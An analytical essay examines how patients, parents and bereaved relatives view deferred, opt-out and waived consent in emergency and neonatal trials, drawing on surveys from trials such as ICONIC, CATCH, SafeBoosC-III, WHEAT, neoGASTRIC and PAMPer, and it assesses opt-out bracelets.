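Patients' approval of deferred consent means less when they do not know what they are approving. The ICONIC trial compared two oxygen levels for intensive care patients on ventilators. Van der Wal, Grim and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent*, surveyed 197 of its Dutch patients about six months after enrolment. Of these, 61% were content that the study had started without their consent, but 59% had not known they were in it.

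A representative alone had given consent for 136 of these patients, which may explain why many did not know. But only 21 of the 61 patients who had signed a form themselves remembered doing so. In INCEPTION, seven of the 32 respondents (21.9%) said they had not been aware of the trial. Twenty-five remembered being told about it in person, and 19 remembered the written information.

Forgetting a conversation is different from never having had it, because a patient who understood the trial and agreed or refused at the time had some control. But a survey cannot show whether she understood at the time, and other evidence suggests that many people did not. Van den Bos and colleagues interviewed 23 people, of whom only five knew that their treatment had been chosen at random, and most thought that taking part meant only follow-up. One father in CATCH thought the trial was about a urinary catheter,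 because staff called the tubes in his child's veins "lines" while the leaflet called them catheters.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that patients often mistook trials for ordinary care, assuming that doctors had picked the best treatment for them. This mistake is known as the therapeutic misconception. Support for deferred consent dropped considerably when researchers explained clearly that treatment was assigned at random. Some of the approval in these surveys is therefore probably for urgent treatment without paperwork, which hardly anyone would oppose.

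People asked for consent during an emergency do not necessarily understand it better than people asked afterwards. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe women who signed consent forms while bleeding heavily after childbirth and said they could have been signing anything. In CATCH, 97% of parents asked afterwards said they had understood the information, compared with 98% of parents asked before planned surgery. These figures reflect parents' own judgements, which can be far from the facts, as with the father who had the wrong catheter in mind.

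### Refusing after the trial has started

Some people who refuse consent once they can decide may never have wanted to be in the trial. ICONIC lost 125 of 789 patients (about 16%) because they or their representatives declined consent. In ULTRA, which also used deferred consent in Dutch hospitals, only eight of 955 people declined or withdrew.

People sometimes refuse consent for reasons other than an objection to being enrolled without it. The three people in the ULTRA survey who had declined all gave other reasons. One CATCH family refused because a nurse started explaining the trial while staff were moving their child from the ambulance bed to the intensive care bed. They thought they would have agreed if the nurse had come at a better time.

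Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. Among the parents surveyed in CATCH, 95% of those asked afterwards had agreed, compared with 86% of those asked beforehand. Parents may have found it easier to say yes once the crisis had passed, or they may have seen little point in refusing when the catheter was already in. A relative in one of the stroke trials told van den Bos and colleagues that "what's done is done", and two ICONIC patients wrote that they felt forced to agree because the study had begun.

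In ICONIC, 89% of respondents said they would have agreed to take part if asked beforehand. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that enrolment matched people's wishes, but the respondents were survivors who knew how things had turned out. Patients with a better quality of life were more likely to be content with deferred consent. Similarly, people in PAMPer, an American trial of plasma for severe bleeding, were more accepting when interviewers asked them to imagine that the treatment had saved lives.

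### The people who did not answer

The surveys leave out many of the people most likely to object. The ICONIC survey excluded the 125 patients for whom consent was refused, and it could not include those who had died. ULTRA's team did not write to the families of patients who had died, for fear of hurting them, or to anyone who had objected to further research. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that these groups may be more negative.

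They also calculated the worst case, in which all 46 people who received the questionnaire but did not reply disapproved. The 82 supporters would still be 61% of the 135. The same calculation gives much weaker results for the other two Dutch surveys.

| Survey | Known to approve | Replied | Could have replied | Approval if everyone else disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA | 82 | 89 | 135 | 61% |
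| ICONIC | About 120 | 197 | 362 | 33% |
| INCEPTION | 26 | 32 | 105 | 25% |

The INCEPTION figure is so low because only 38 people received a questionnaire, of whom 32 responded. The team had hoped to reach 105, but many contact details were out of date and some people declined.

Even in ULTRA, majority support is certain only among the 135 people who were sent the survey, of whom 82 were known supporters. If the survey had gone to 30 more people and all of them had disapproved, the known supporters would have been 82 of 165, just under half. The survey probably left out far more than 30 people, because its two hospitals enrolled most of ULTRA's 955 patients.

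It is very unlikely that everyone the survey missed disapproved, so a more realistic correction weights each group by its actual size. Of the 105 people in INCEPTION, 57 were relatives of patients who had died before anyone could ask for consent. Only eight of these relatives answered the survey, and two of them opposed the procedure, compared with one of the other 24 respondents. If those replies were typical of their groups, about 15% of all 105 people would be opposed, rather than the 9.4% found among respondents. Eight replies are too few to rely on, and Eussen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But the example suggests that selection bias could hide a fair amount of opposition to deferred consent, though not enough to make opponents the majority.

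The evidence on deferred consent in children also largely lacks the children's own views and is almost entirely about what their parents thought. Under CATCH's rules, staff had to seek a child's own agreement as soon as the child was well enough. Of 1,485 children in the trial, 274 were over five and may have been old enough for such a conversation, but the trial received only three forms recording a child's agreement. Staff said that children were often drowsy, had developmental delays or went home too soon.

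### When the patient has died

Bereaved families disagree about whether they would want to know. *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think* describes a postal survey about a hypothetical trial of two common fluids, sent to 220 families whose children had had meningitis or a related blood infection. Only 68 families replied, 19 of them bereaved. About two-thirds of parents would have let their child join without an explanation beforehand, and the proportion was similar whether or not the child had survived.

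Bereaved parents and other parents differed more over what should happen if a child died before staff had mentioned the trial. Two-thirds of the bereaved parents who answered (12 of 18) disagreed that it would be better never to tell the family, compared with 37% of the other parents (18 of 49). The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06), but it is a reason not to let other people guess what bereaved parents want. Five of the 18 bereaved parents felt strongly that nobody should tell the family. One parent thought the news would only have led to pointless questions, since both fluids were safe and in common use.

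The survey team considered non-response bias unlikely because bereaved and other families had replied at similar rates. This gives some reassurance about the mix of families, but parents who replied may still have held different views from those who didn't. The sample also came from a meningitis charity's members, who may be unusually interested in research.

Investigators, like families, are divided. Pocock, Dove and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of approaches used in cardiac arrest trials to inform relatives*, obtained details of 64 trials that had enrolled patients without prior consent. When a patient died, investigators in 28 trials (44%) contacted the relatives directly. In 11 (17%) they only put up posters or published general information, and in 25 (39%) they told relatives nothing. American rules require investigators to try to tell the family, while British law contains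 no explicit instruction. Investigators who told relatives nothing most often said that no rule required them to inform families, and in 12 trials they thought doing so would be inappropriate.

The British POSED study, which compared shock strengths for restarting the heart, tried contacting relatives directly. *Informing relatives of non-surviving patients about research participation following out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Pocock, Deakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team planned to send a condolence letter to the relatives of 33 patients who had died. The letter mentioned the study and offered more information. The team sent only 18 letters, mostly because they could not find the next of kin's details or confirm them from a second source. They required the second source to avoid sending a letter about a death to the wrong person.

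Nobody complained or asked a question. Pocock and colleagues recognise that this does not prove the letters were acceptable, since they never asked the recipients. As with opt-out letters, silence is hard to interpret, because a relative might have found the letter comforting, been too upset to answer it, or thrown it away unread.

The work took about half an hour per patient. The team estimated that the same work would cost almost £30,000 in a trial of 3,462 patients, or less than £9 a patient. That seems affordable for a large trial, so the harder problem is that hospitals and ambulance services do not reliably record whom to contact.

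### When to ask, who should ask and what to say

Parents and patients mostly want staff to wait until the immediate danger has passed. In the meningitis survey, 70% wanted to hear about the trial as soon as their child was stable. A fixed target, such as CATCH's 48 hours, is a poor guide. One mother was approached the day after admission, just when doctors had told her they thought her son was brain dead. Woolfall et al. advise researchers to check with colleagues before approaching a family. If treatment is still going on, though, staff should ask at the first reasonable moment, even if some families would prefer more time.

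People disagree most about timing after a death. Of the 26 cardiac arrest trials that contacted relatives directly and reported the timing, 15 did so within 24 hours, and the longest delay was 90 days. POSED's advisers suggested anything from four weeks to six months, and the team settled on four to six weeks. Some bereaved parents in the meningitis survey said only that they should be told when they were able to take it in. No single date will suit everyone, so investigators could tell families early that more information is available and let them choose when to have it.

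The studies give better guidance on who should speak to the family. A CATCH mother whose child had died thought that nurses would know best when to approach parents. Experience also helps, since nurses new to deferred consent were nervous about it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that less experienced research nurses in Britain tended to avoid enrolling patients who could not give written consent beforehand, which could bias a trial and deprive patients of a place in it. When a patient cannot decide, 84% of ICONIC respondents wanted the same representative who received news about the patient's medical care to make the decision.

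Staff should explain plainly that the trial has already begun, why nobody asked for consent first, how the treatment was randomly assigned, whether hospitals already use it, and what a refusal would still change. Most parents in the meningitis survey who chose a format wanted both a conversation and written information. One conversation may not be enough. Several INCEPTION relatives said that a later meeting with doctors had helped them understand the trial, and van der Wal and colleagues want researchers to keep explaining a study after people have agreed to it.

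Doctors and nurses in CATCH disagreed about whether blood could be taken for research before that first conversation. The trial needed about half a millilitre of extra blood for a research test. The doctors thought this trivial, but nurses at three of the four hospitals in the focus groups refused to take research samples until parents had agreed. Parents were less troubled, although some had not realised that the trial involved extra blood. The nurses had a good point, because the emergency justified putting in a catheter at once, but a test done purely for research needs a separate reason to go ahead before parents agree.

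Views also differ on whether to say anything before treatment. In FEAST, an African trial of emergency fluids for children, staff sought brief spoken agreement first and full consent later. According to Woolfall and colleagues, parents and staff saw the spoken agreement as a protection, but FEAST's researchers doubted that parents in such distress could understand or choose freely. The meningitis survey argues against this approach because most of the parents it surveyed would let their child join without any explanation. But those parents may still prefer to be told beforehand, and being told matters most to the minority who would refuse.

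## Trials in newborn babies: prior, opt-out and deferred consent compared

Babies cannot consent to trials, so researchers ask their parents. The parents of a newborn are usually in the same building, so they are much easier to find than the family of someone whose heart has stopped in the street. But they may be in no state to think about research. The mother may be in labour, drowsy from an anaesthetic or seriously ill, and the father may be afraid of losing both her and the baby. Some trials test treatments that staff give within minutes of birth. Sloss, Dawson and colleagues, in *Observational study of parental opinion of deferred consent for neonatal research*, cite evidence that fewer than 30% of parents may be able to give valid consent just before the birth.

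Investigators could ask for consent earlier in the pregnancy, when parents are calmer, but the baby may never need the treatment. Wilman, Megone and colleagues reviewed studies of parents' views in *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials* (2015) and found that some parents saw no point in considering a trial so early ("it will never happen to me"), while others became anxious. In trials of premature babies, doctors may also expect an early birth that doesn't happen. Den Boer, Houtlosser and colleagues interviewed 46 staff of newborn units in Leiden and Philadelphia for *Deferred consent for delivery room studies* (2020), and one found it very unpleasant to burden parents with a study when the baby then arrived too late to qualify.

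### The babies that prior consent misses

SUPPORT was an American trial of oxygen levels and breathing support in extremely premature babies. Its investigators asked for consent before birth, so they missed many women who reached hospital just before delivering. They later compared the enrolled babies with eligible babies they had missed. Mothers of enrolled babies tended to be better off, and more of them had received steroids, which doctors give before a premature birth to help the baby's lungs mature. Sloss and colleagues add that the enrolled babies were at lower risk and more likely to survive.

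Asking for consent before birth tends to select babies who have already had better care. A woman who spends two days in hospital before giving birth has time to receive steroids and discuss research, but one who delivers half an hour after arriving may not have time for either. The comparison within SUPPORT was still fair because the trial assigned treatments to enrolled babies at random, but the results may not hold for the sicker babies it left out.

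Deferred consent allows trials to include some of these babies. Sloss and colleagues cite a breathing-support trial in which one hospital introduced deferred consent partway through. The hospital then enrolled a larger share of eligible babies, including more whose mothers had not had enough steroid treatment. Outcomes were similar before and after the change, so leaving out some babies earlier probably did not distort that trial's result much.

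### SafeBoosC-III

The SafeBoosC-III trial let hospitals use prior, deferred or opt-out consent. It tested whether monitoring the oxygen in a premature baby's brain, through a sensor on the head, would help prevent death and severe brain injury. Monitoring had to start within six hours of birth and continued for the first three days. Vestager, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III*, report that 70 hospitals in 17 countries enrolled 1,601 babies. The protocol listed the advantages and drawbacks of each type of consent and left the choice to local investigators and their ethics committees.

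Most investigators chose the consent procedure they knew. Of the 61 hospitals that supplied data on consent, 43 used only prior consent, seven used only deferred consent, none used only opt-out consent, and 11 used more than one procedure.

| Procedure | Babies enrolled | Parents who later said no | What that number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | 1,082 | 3 (0.3%) | Parents who agreed and then changed their minds |
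| Deferred consent | 504 | 18 (3.6%) | Parents who did not agree when staff asked after enrolment |
| Opt-out | 16 | Not reported | |

(The published figures add up to 1,602, one more than the trial's total.)

The rate for deferred consent is about 13 times the rate for prior consent, but the two rates measure different things. The 18 families in the deferred consent group had never agreed to the trial, whereas the three in the prior consent group had agreed and then withdrew. The table omits parents who refused prior consent, because their babies never entered the trial. Vestager and colleagues do not say how many refused.

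Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 families are eligible and 100 of them object to the trial. If staff ask beforehand, those 100 decline, 900 babies enter, and perhaps three families (0.3%) withdraw later. If staff ask afterwards, all 1,000 babies enter and the 100 families (10%) refuse, although the families' views are the same in both cases. To find out whether deferred consent led to more refusals, one would have to compare the 18 with the number of parents who declined beforehand.

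The 18 refusals still matter because, as Vestager and colleagues point out, these parents had to face that their child had been in research they did not approve of, and the trial lost the babies' data. The number of unwilling families may be higher, since some parents probably go along with a trial that has already begun.

### What the ethics committees rejected

Committees approved opt-out at six hospitals and rejected it at another six. The law required some of these rejections, because Denmark and Switzerland do not allow opt-out in clinical trials. Vestager and colleagues count only one rejection of deferred consent, but the committee comments they print describe two, in Denmark and Greece.

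The Danish committee thought six hours was long enough to ask parents for consent, especially as the mother is always in the hospital. The Greek committee objected that the trial might change the course of a baby's illness, and said parents should know and agree in advance even if the change was for the better. It did accept opt-out, which at least meant telling parents first.

Other committees were more flexible. A Swiss hospital got permission for deferred consent after promising to ask parents beforehand whenever possible, and to enrol a baby without asking only if there were no obvious signs against it. One Spanish committee approved all three procedures after the investigator explained that babies in the comparison group would get standard treatment. Its president thought the trial was close enough to routine practice that it didn't need parents' consent at all.

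The Danish argument is convincing when parents are well and calm, as Vestager and colleagues accept some are, even after a very premature birth. It is much less convincing when the mother spends most of the six hours in surgery. The Swiss arrangement handles this better because staff can treat the two families differently. But it depends on staff judging fairly who is fit to be asked, and they may be tempted to skip a difficult conversation.

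Hospitals reported only 23 concerns about the trial during its first six months at each site, most of them from staff. This is weak evidence that parents were content, because nobody sent reminders to report concerns and some staff may not have known that they should. In one case, a doctor on duty over a long weekend asked parents for deferred consent, and they refused because they had already been asked about too many studies during the pregnancy. Five days later another doctor explained the trial in detail, away from the intensive care unit, and they agreed, saying the information had changed their minds. But asking again after a refusal can wear people down, and these parents had already complained of too many requests.

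### How opt-out worked in the WHEAT pilot

Sixteen babies are too few to show how opt-out works, but two British trials used it for every baby. One of them, the WHEAT pilot, compared continuing milk feeds with stopping them around blood transfusions in babies born before 30 weeks of pregnancy. The aim was to prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease. According to Oxford University Hospitals' *WithHolding Enteral Feeds Around Blood Transfusion (WHEAT International Trial)*, it affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Some doctors think feeding during a transfusion raises the risk, while others think stopping is more dangerous, and both practices were already in use in British hospitals.

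British ethics committees did not agree on whether opt-out was acceptable here. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2017), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted the WHEAT design to several committees, which reached inconsistent decisions about opt-out consent. The pilot eventually got approval for this procedure, which McLeish, Alderdice and colleagues (2020) describe in *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process*:

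1. A member of staff explained the trial to parents, usually within 48 hours of the baby's admission, and gave them a two-page leaflet.
2. Staff told them that every eligible baby was in the trial unless the parents opted out, which they could do at any time by telling any member of staff.
3. Staff recorded that the parents had received the information and had not opted out. Nobody signed a form.

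McLeish and colleagues interviewed 11 parents and 10 staff, and found that many staff had not followed the opt-out procedure but had asked parents for spoken consent first. Ten of the parents remembered hearing about the trial and then having to say whether they wanted to take part. The other parent did not remember any discussion.

One reason they gave was that the computer system prompted them to confirm that parents had consented, and they did not feel able to do so without hearing a yes. Some were unsure how to explain an opt-out, and one thought it wrong to go ahead without agreement. A nurse described going back to parents so often for a decision that it felt like harassing them, which the procedure was supposed to avoid.

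The interviews therefore show little about how parents experience real opt-out enrolment. Parents who understood the idea did not think it took away their right to decide, and several preferred not having to make an active choice. One couple had so much else going on that they left the decision to the doctors. None of the parents mentioned necrotising enterocolitis, although the leaflet explained that the trial was about it. Parents who had opted out might have been more critical, but the team did not have permission to interview them.

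The pilot does not show how many parents opted out, because regulators did not let the investigators use the data needed to calculate the rate (Gale, Modi and colleagues, 2019, *The WHEAT pilot trial*). According to ISRCTN's *The WHEAT Pilot Trial*, the investigators randomised 179 of the 367 babies admitted (49%). The remaining 188 include babies who were not eligible, so the number of opt-outs could be far lower than 188. It is reasonable to protect the privacy of people who refuse, but a simple count of refusals would hardly threaten it.

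After treatments were assigned, eight families took their babies out of the assigned treatment in the group of 82 whose feeds were to stop, and none did so among the 97 whose feeds continued. Many parents disliked leaving a tiny baby unfed for about 12 hours. One doctor had told hesitant parents to let the computer choose first, since they could still opt out afterwards. The right to opt out later gave parents real control over their baby's treatment, but it could also bias a trial, because the families who stay in one group may come to differ from those in the other. The pilot reduced this problem by keeping the data of all but two babies.

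A much larger successor, WHEAT International, is under way in Britain and Canada. Decentrialz's *withholding enteral feeds around blood transfusion international*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a parent's opt-out as a reason for exclusion, so the trial has kept opt-out consent. According to Tundra Space's *The WHEAT International Trial*, it is due to include 4,333 babies and finish in March 2027. Its results have not yet been published.

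### A larger test of opt-out

neoGASTRIC tested whether premature babies reach full milk feeds sooner if staff stop routinely measuring what is in their stomachs. It closed in February 2026 with 7,427 babies, which NPEU's *neoGASTRIC Trial Completes Recruitment* (2026) describes as the largest individually randomised trial ever conducted in newborns. Staff had to give parents a leaflet and a chance to opt out before randomising the baby.

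*Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* (Mitchell, Andrzejewska and colleagues, 2025) studied the procedure at four British units while the trial was recruiting. By then, parents of 152 out of 2,043 babies (7.4%) had opted out. Most of the 85 parents who answered a questionnaire remembered getting written or spoken information, and 82% thought staff had approached them at a convenient time. Only 18 of the 85 had noticed a poster or banner, although the banners were over 180 centimetres tall and prominently placed.

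Interviews with 15 parents showed that some mothers had heard about the trial at a very bad time, during labour. One thought she had been in labour for about 13 hours, with an epidural and nothing to eat or drink, and could not remember any leaflet. She praised the doctor's explanation, but the doctor stood waiting for an answer, so she and her husband could not discuss it in private. As in WHEAT, some staff were in effect asking for spoken consent.

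Babies could join neoGASTRIC only until they were taking a certain amount of milk. The most premature babies took several days to reach that amount, so staff had time to choose a good moment to approach parents. Stronger babies could reach it much sooner, so staff had to hurry. One staff member described parents who opted out because they felt overwhelmed, then rejoined after a clearer explanation. An early opt-out may therefore be due more to exhaustion than to an objection to the trial. The same exhaustion probably kept other parents silent, so their babies were enrolled by default.

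### What parents and staff think of deferred consent

At the Royal Women's Hospital in Melbourne, Sloss and colleagues interviewed 100 parents whose babies had joined trials through deferred consent. Most of the trials compared ways of helping babies to breathe at birth, so the treatment was usually over before staff asked for consent. All 100 parents had consented, and 89 were satisfied with the process. The complaints were mostly about timing, such as staff approaching parents while they were cuddling the baby.

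Parents' satisfaction does not distinguish deferred from prior consent very well. Researchers had also sought prior consent from 62 of the same parents for other studies, and 57 (92%) were satisfied with that too. Asking which procedure parents preferred distinguished the two better. Prior consent would not have been preferable according to 51 parents, while 24 said it would and 25 were unsure.

Seven parents thought they would have refused if asked beforehand, mainly because they were too stressed to consider research. One was glad that staff had waited to ask. These parents were content with an enrolment that prior consent would have prevented, so a refusal in a crisis does not always reflect a settled objection. Staff would still have had to respect a refusal made at the time.

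Some parents may also have agreed because refusing seemed pointless. About a quarter (26%) said one reason was that their baby had already received the study treatment, and one felt there had been no choice. Researchers had also asked 62 of the parents about another study before it began. Twelve of them had not agreed to such a study, but all 62 agreed to a trial in which researchers asked afterwards. The studies were different, so the timing of the request may explain only part of this.

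The sample leaves out the families most likely to object. Six of the 190 families approached for deferred consent had refused it, and the team did not manage to interview any of them. It also chose not to approach 12 families whose babies had died. The 89 satisfied parents are 47% of the 190 families, so a majority was probably satisfied, but the study is not enough to establish this.

Parents were much less favourable in an earlier Canadian survey, which asked 102 parents and expectant parents about hypothetical trials of a drug for babies who were not breathing at birth. They were uncomfortable with waived, deferred and opt-out consent, and least comfortable with opt-out. They said researchers should ask for consent rather than assume it. Over half were comfortable giving consent at a visit during pregnancy.

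McLeish and colleagues point out that this survey concerned new treatments, whereas WHEAT compared two that hospitals already used. Parents in Melbourne had also been through the emergency themselves and knew how their babies were doing. But they had all said yes, while the Canadian sample could include people who would have refused. It was not representative either, because only about a third of those invited agreed to take part and most were well-educated women. Together, the surveys suggest that many parents dislike these procedures in the abstract, but most who agree afterwards to a low-risk trial do not resent it.

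Later surveys have the same gap. *Parental Perspectives on a Trial Using Waived Informed Consent at Birth* (Katheria, Schmolzer and colleagues, 2023) reports 121 responses, 92% of which rated the procedure acceptable. In a German-language study of breathing tubes, the parents of 13 babies refused to take part and gave no further views. *Parental perceptions of informed consent in a study of tracheal intubations* suggests that the other parents may have accepted deferred consent because they were grateful for a life-saving procedure and their babies did well, but it has no evidence to test this.

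Most of the staff whom den Boer and colleagues interviewed preferred prior consent but thought that research at birth also needed deferred consent. They worried that parents would see the enrolment as already settled. One noticed that parents agreed more readily when asked afterwards because their baby had already been enrolled. None of the Leiden staff who had used deferred consent reported a negative reaction from parents, but parents may not complain to the people looking after their baby.

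### Is opt-out better than deferred consent?

Vestager and colleagues argue that opt-out is better in principle for trials of treatments already in common use, because parents can refuse before their baby enters the trial. Only a refusal at that stage can keep a baby out, since later consent cannot authorise what staff have already done. They also value the openness of opt-out and want researchers to use it more. Only 16 babies joined SafeBoosC-III through opt-out, too few to test whether it works better in practice.

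The best reply is that parents need to be able to use their chance to object. A mother who hears about a trial between contractions may not take in that her baby will be in it unless she objects. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that investigators should consider deferred consent when a treatment is urgent, even though most parents and staff in their study supported opt-out. Deferred consent lets staff wait until parents can listen, and it requires parents to give an answer. Under opt-out, a mother who took nothing in may never hear about the trial again. Vestager and colleagues concede that a note in the records does not prove that parents understood they had a choice.

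Suppose 100 families would refuse a trial if they understood it and felt free to say no (all numbers here are invented). Under opt-out, 60 of them understand the explanation and object, so their babies stay out. The other 40 babies remain in the trial, perhaps without their parents ever realising it. Under deferred consent, all 100 babies enter. If 70 families refuse when staff ask afterwards, 30 babies remain, and their parents at least know about it. In this example, opt-out protects more babies from unwanted treatment, but deferred consent leaves fewer unwilling families in the trial at the end.

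The chance to refuse beforehand matters most when treatment is brief. In SafeBoosC-III, a refusal on the first day could still prevent two days of monitoring. In a delivery room, treatment may last only seconds, so a later refusal can only keep the baby's data from being used. But parents in delivery-room trials are also the least able to refuse beforehand.

Investigators also cannot assume that treatments in common use are safe. The SAIL trial, which ran in both Leiden and Philadelphia, compared long first inflations of a premature baby's lungs with ordinary short ones. Dutch doctors regarded both as standard care, and the Leiden team could use deferred consent. In the United States, long inflations departed from the national guideline, and the Philadelphia team had to get parents' consent first. The trial stopped early after a safety review found more early deaths among the smallest babies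 given long inflations. Some Dutch babies would have had long inflations even without the trial, but their parents could still reasonably have wanted a chance to refuse.

Opt-out has a different weakness when there is plenty of time. If a nurse can explain the trial to parents and make sure they know they can refuse, she can usually also ask whether they agree. Staff in WHEAT and neoGASTRIC often did that. Opt-out then makes a difference only for parents who give no answer. It may spare some of them a decision they do not want to make, but others will be silent because they have not understood.

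Investigators can combine opt-out and deferred consent. Den Boer and colleagues describe an arrangement in which parents hear about a trial beforehand and can opt out, and staff then ask for explicit consent to use the data after the birth. This would have suited a Melbourne parent who regretted that nobody had mentioned the trial during a week on the antenatal ward. It would also protect parents who missed the first explanation, because staff would have to speak to them again. A woman who arrives minutes before delivery would still have no say beforehand, so a committee would have to justify enrolling her baby without it.

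## Refusing in advance and withdrawing later

A woman who reaches hospital minutes before giving birth might have refused a trial months earlier if somebody had told her about it, and she can still withdraw if she is enrolled without her consent. But a person can refuse in advance or withdraw later and still get the treatment she wanted to avoid.

### What counts as an exit

A person in a trial may want to avoid the treatment or to keep her records out of the study, and some procedures allow only one of these. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of devices that disinfect the air in nursing homes. If a resident objects, even after the trial has started, researchers permanently delete all the data they have collected about her. But the trial assigns the devices to whole homes, so she would have to move out to avoid exposure. In PRESSURE,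 a blood pressure trial in critically ill children, parents could stop the assigned treatment, but staff kept a small set of data.

To see what an exit from exposure requires, it helps to follow a refusal from the person who makes it to the moment it takes effect. She can't refuse something she has never heard of, or decide sensibly with no time to think. Once she has decided, she may still give up if refusing is expensive or tiring. Her decision then has to get to the doctor or ambulance crew who would otherwise treat her. They must be able to keep the treatment away from her once they know, which staff in the French nursing homes could not do for one resident. And all of this has to happen before the treatment does its harm. That gives a test with six parts:

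1. She knows about the exposure and knows that she may refuse it.
2. She has time to decide.
3. She can refuse at little cost to herself.
4. Her refusal reaches the people who must honour it.
5. Honouring it stops the exposure.
6. She can refuse before the harm is done.

A person can still be exposed to the intervention if any one of the six parts is missing. Parts 1 to 3 resemble Simmons's conditions for tacit consent and test whether her silence counts as consent. Parts 4 to 6 test whether an objection would have any effect. The Nudge study met all six for anyone who read its packet, because people had four weeks to mail back an opt-out form free of charge, and staff sent no text messages to those who did.

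An exit from data use needs the same six parts, applied to the records instead of the treatment. Part 6 is much easier to meet for records, because researchers can delete a file weeks after creating it but cannot take back an injection. Investigators in emergency trials can therefore nearly always offer participants some control over their data, but seldom any over their treatment.

### Opt-out bracelets

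Since 1996, the United States has let investigators enrol people without consent in some trials for life-threatening conditions. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must test a treatment that could directly benefit patients and would work only if given before doctors could realistically get consent. Investigators have to publicise the trial and consult the local community beforehand, then tell patients or their families about their enrolment as soon as they can. Several American trials have also let people refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet.

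The Center for Injury Science at the University of Alabama at Birmingham gives out silicone bracelets engraved with the words "Opt Out of Research". People can request one by telephone or email, or collect it from an office at the hospital, and they have to wear it for as long as the trials are running. The centre warns them that the bracelet may not be on their wrist while staff are treating them, and that they "might still be enrolled". If so, the centre will destroy all the information from their enrolment, but a person who ordered the bracelet to avoid an experimental drug will already have received it.

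Most people never order a bracelet because they don't know that the trial exists. One trial tested PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying blood substitute for people who were bleeding heavily. Patients received it in the ambulance and for 12 hours after they arrived at hospital (Stonecipher, 2007, *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*). While the trial was under way, Triner, Jacoby and colleagues surveyed 497 patients and visitors in a city emergency department (2007, *Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research*). Only 39 (8%) had heard of the trial, and 19 (4%) could name a risk or benefit of taking part.

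Relias Media's *ED patients unsure about waiving consent* reports that the team questioned about half of these people after widespread press reports on PolyHeme, but awareness of the trial stayed at about 8%. Roughly a third of respondents strongly disagreed with enrolling themselves or their relatives in such a study. Triner asked how most people could opt out of a study they did not know about. People who had heard of the trial were more likely to accept this kind of enrolment, so awareness was probably below 8% among those who would have wanted to refuse.

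The PAMPer trial, which tested giving plasma to badly injured patients in air ambulances, provides evidence from people who were in a trial. Its investigators offered bracelets by telephone and email, and publicised the trial through radio, newspapers, random telephone calls, websites, videos and flyers. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports later interviews about enrolments at the Pittsburgh site with 93 people, made up of 36 patients and 57 relatives or other surrogates.

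- None of the 93 knew that they could have opted out.
- None remembered hearing about the trial through its publicity.
- Eight (8.6%) said they would have opted out if they had known.
- Forty-five (48.4%) did not recall the enrolment at all.

Some of them may have forgotten the publicity, which ran in 2012 and 2013, because the interviews took place a median of 3.5 years after enrolment. But the trial enrolled patients from May 2014 to October 2017, so anyone who moved to the area after the publicity ended and before they were enrolled would have missed it. The survey's exclusion of people who wore a bracelet, and so stayed out of the trial, cannot explain the result, because people who knew about the bracelets and didn't want one would still have been in the sample, and there were none.

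If 8.6% of all 501 PAMPer patients would have refused, the trial enrolled about 43 people against their wishes. The true number could well be higher, because only about a quarter of the living patients with working contact details took part in the survey, and the 32 people who declined the survey after hearing the introduction may have been warier of research. The patients enrolled against their wishes had every right to refuse, but some may have survived because they were in the trial, since plasma turned out to save lives.

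Telling people about the bracelets directly is not enough either. *Protecting study participants in emergency research* (Henry, Perez and colleagues, 2017) describes a telephone consultation in Toronto for PROPPR, an American-led trial comparing mixtures of blood products. Callers explained the trial to 500 people and offered them a bracelet that would keep them out of it. Nobody asked for one, although 12%, about 60 people, said in the same call that they would not find it acceptable to be enrolled.

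Some of these 60 may not have minded much, but even someone with a firm objection had little reason to wear a wristband every day. The Toronto site later enrolled 26 patients in a city of about 2.6 million, so the average resident's chance of entering the trial was about one in 100,000. Returning a form to refuse a trial takes a few minutes, but a wristband is a small nuisance for months or years, and almost no one who wears one will ever need it. The lack of requests is therefore poor evidence that people were willing.

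The consultation also missed most of the trial's eventual patients. The team had phoned people in neighbourhoods with many shootings and stabbings, but Henry and colleagues found that only 27% of the patients lived in the postcodes called. Emergencies are hard to predict, so investigators have to inform a whole region to reach a few dozen future patients. Larger campaigns have the same problem. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports that social media advertisements were viewed more than 1.2 million times, but just over 16,000 people visited the trial's website. Those figures don't show how many of the trial's 2,365 patients knew about it beforehand.

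Henry and colleagues cite American consultations in which 2% to 14% of respondents requested an opt-out bracelet. *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent* (2013) describes one site of a cardiac arrest trial where 50 people asked for 60 bracelets in under two years. Of the 46 who answered a survey, 87% objected to any research without consent, although 70% thought emergency research important. Others had been misinformed about the trial or worried that it would interfere with their end-of-life wishes.

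More people than these 50 probably objected. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* pooled surveys of 42,448 people for 27 American trials and found that 73.0% approved of their own enrolment, while the other 27% opposed it or were unsure.

By a rough calculation, opt-out bracelets protect few of the people who would refuse a trial. Suppose 1,000 people in a region would refuse, and 8% of them hear about the trial, as in the PolyHeme survey. If a quarter of those 80 get a bracelet and wear it, and staff notice 90% of the bracelets (both figures are invented), the procedure protects 18 people. If staff noticed every bracelet, that would rise only to 20, while telling everyone about the trial would raise it to 225.

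Still, the bracelet does let those 18 people avoid exposure. Investigators could extend this protection to more people by replacing trial-specific bracelets with one lasting refusal of all emergency research, since most of the people who requested bracelets in the cardiac arrest trial objected to all such research. A note in the medical record would be less of a burden than a bracelet, but crews would have to identify an unconscious patient and find her record before treating her. Triner considered the opposite approach, a register of people willing to take part, and thought hardly anyone eligible would sign up.

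### The Canadian notification model

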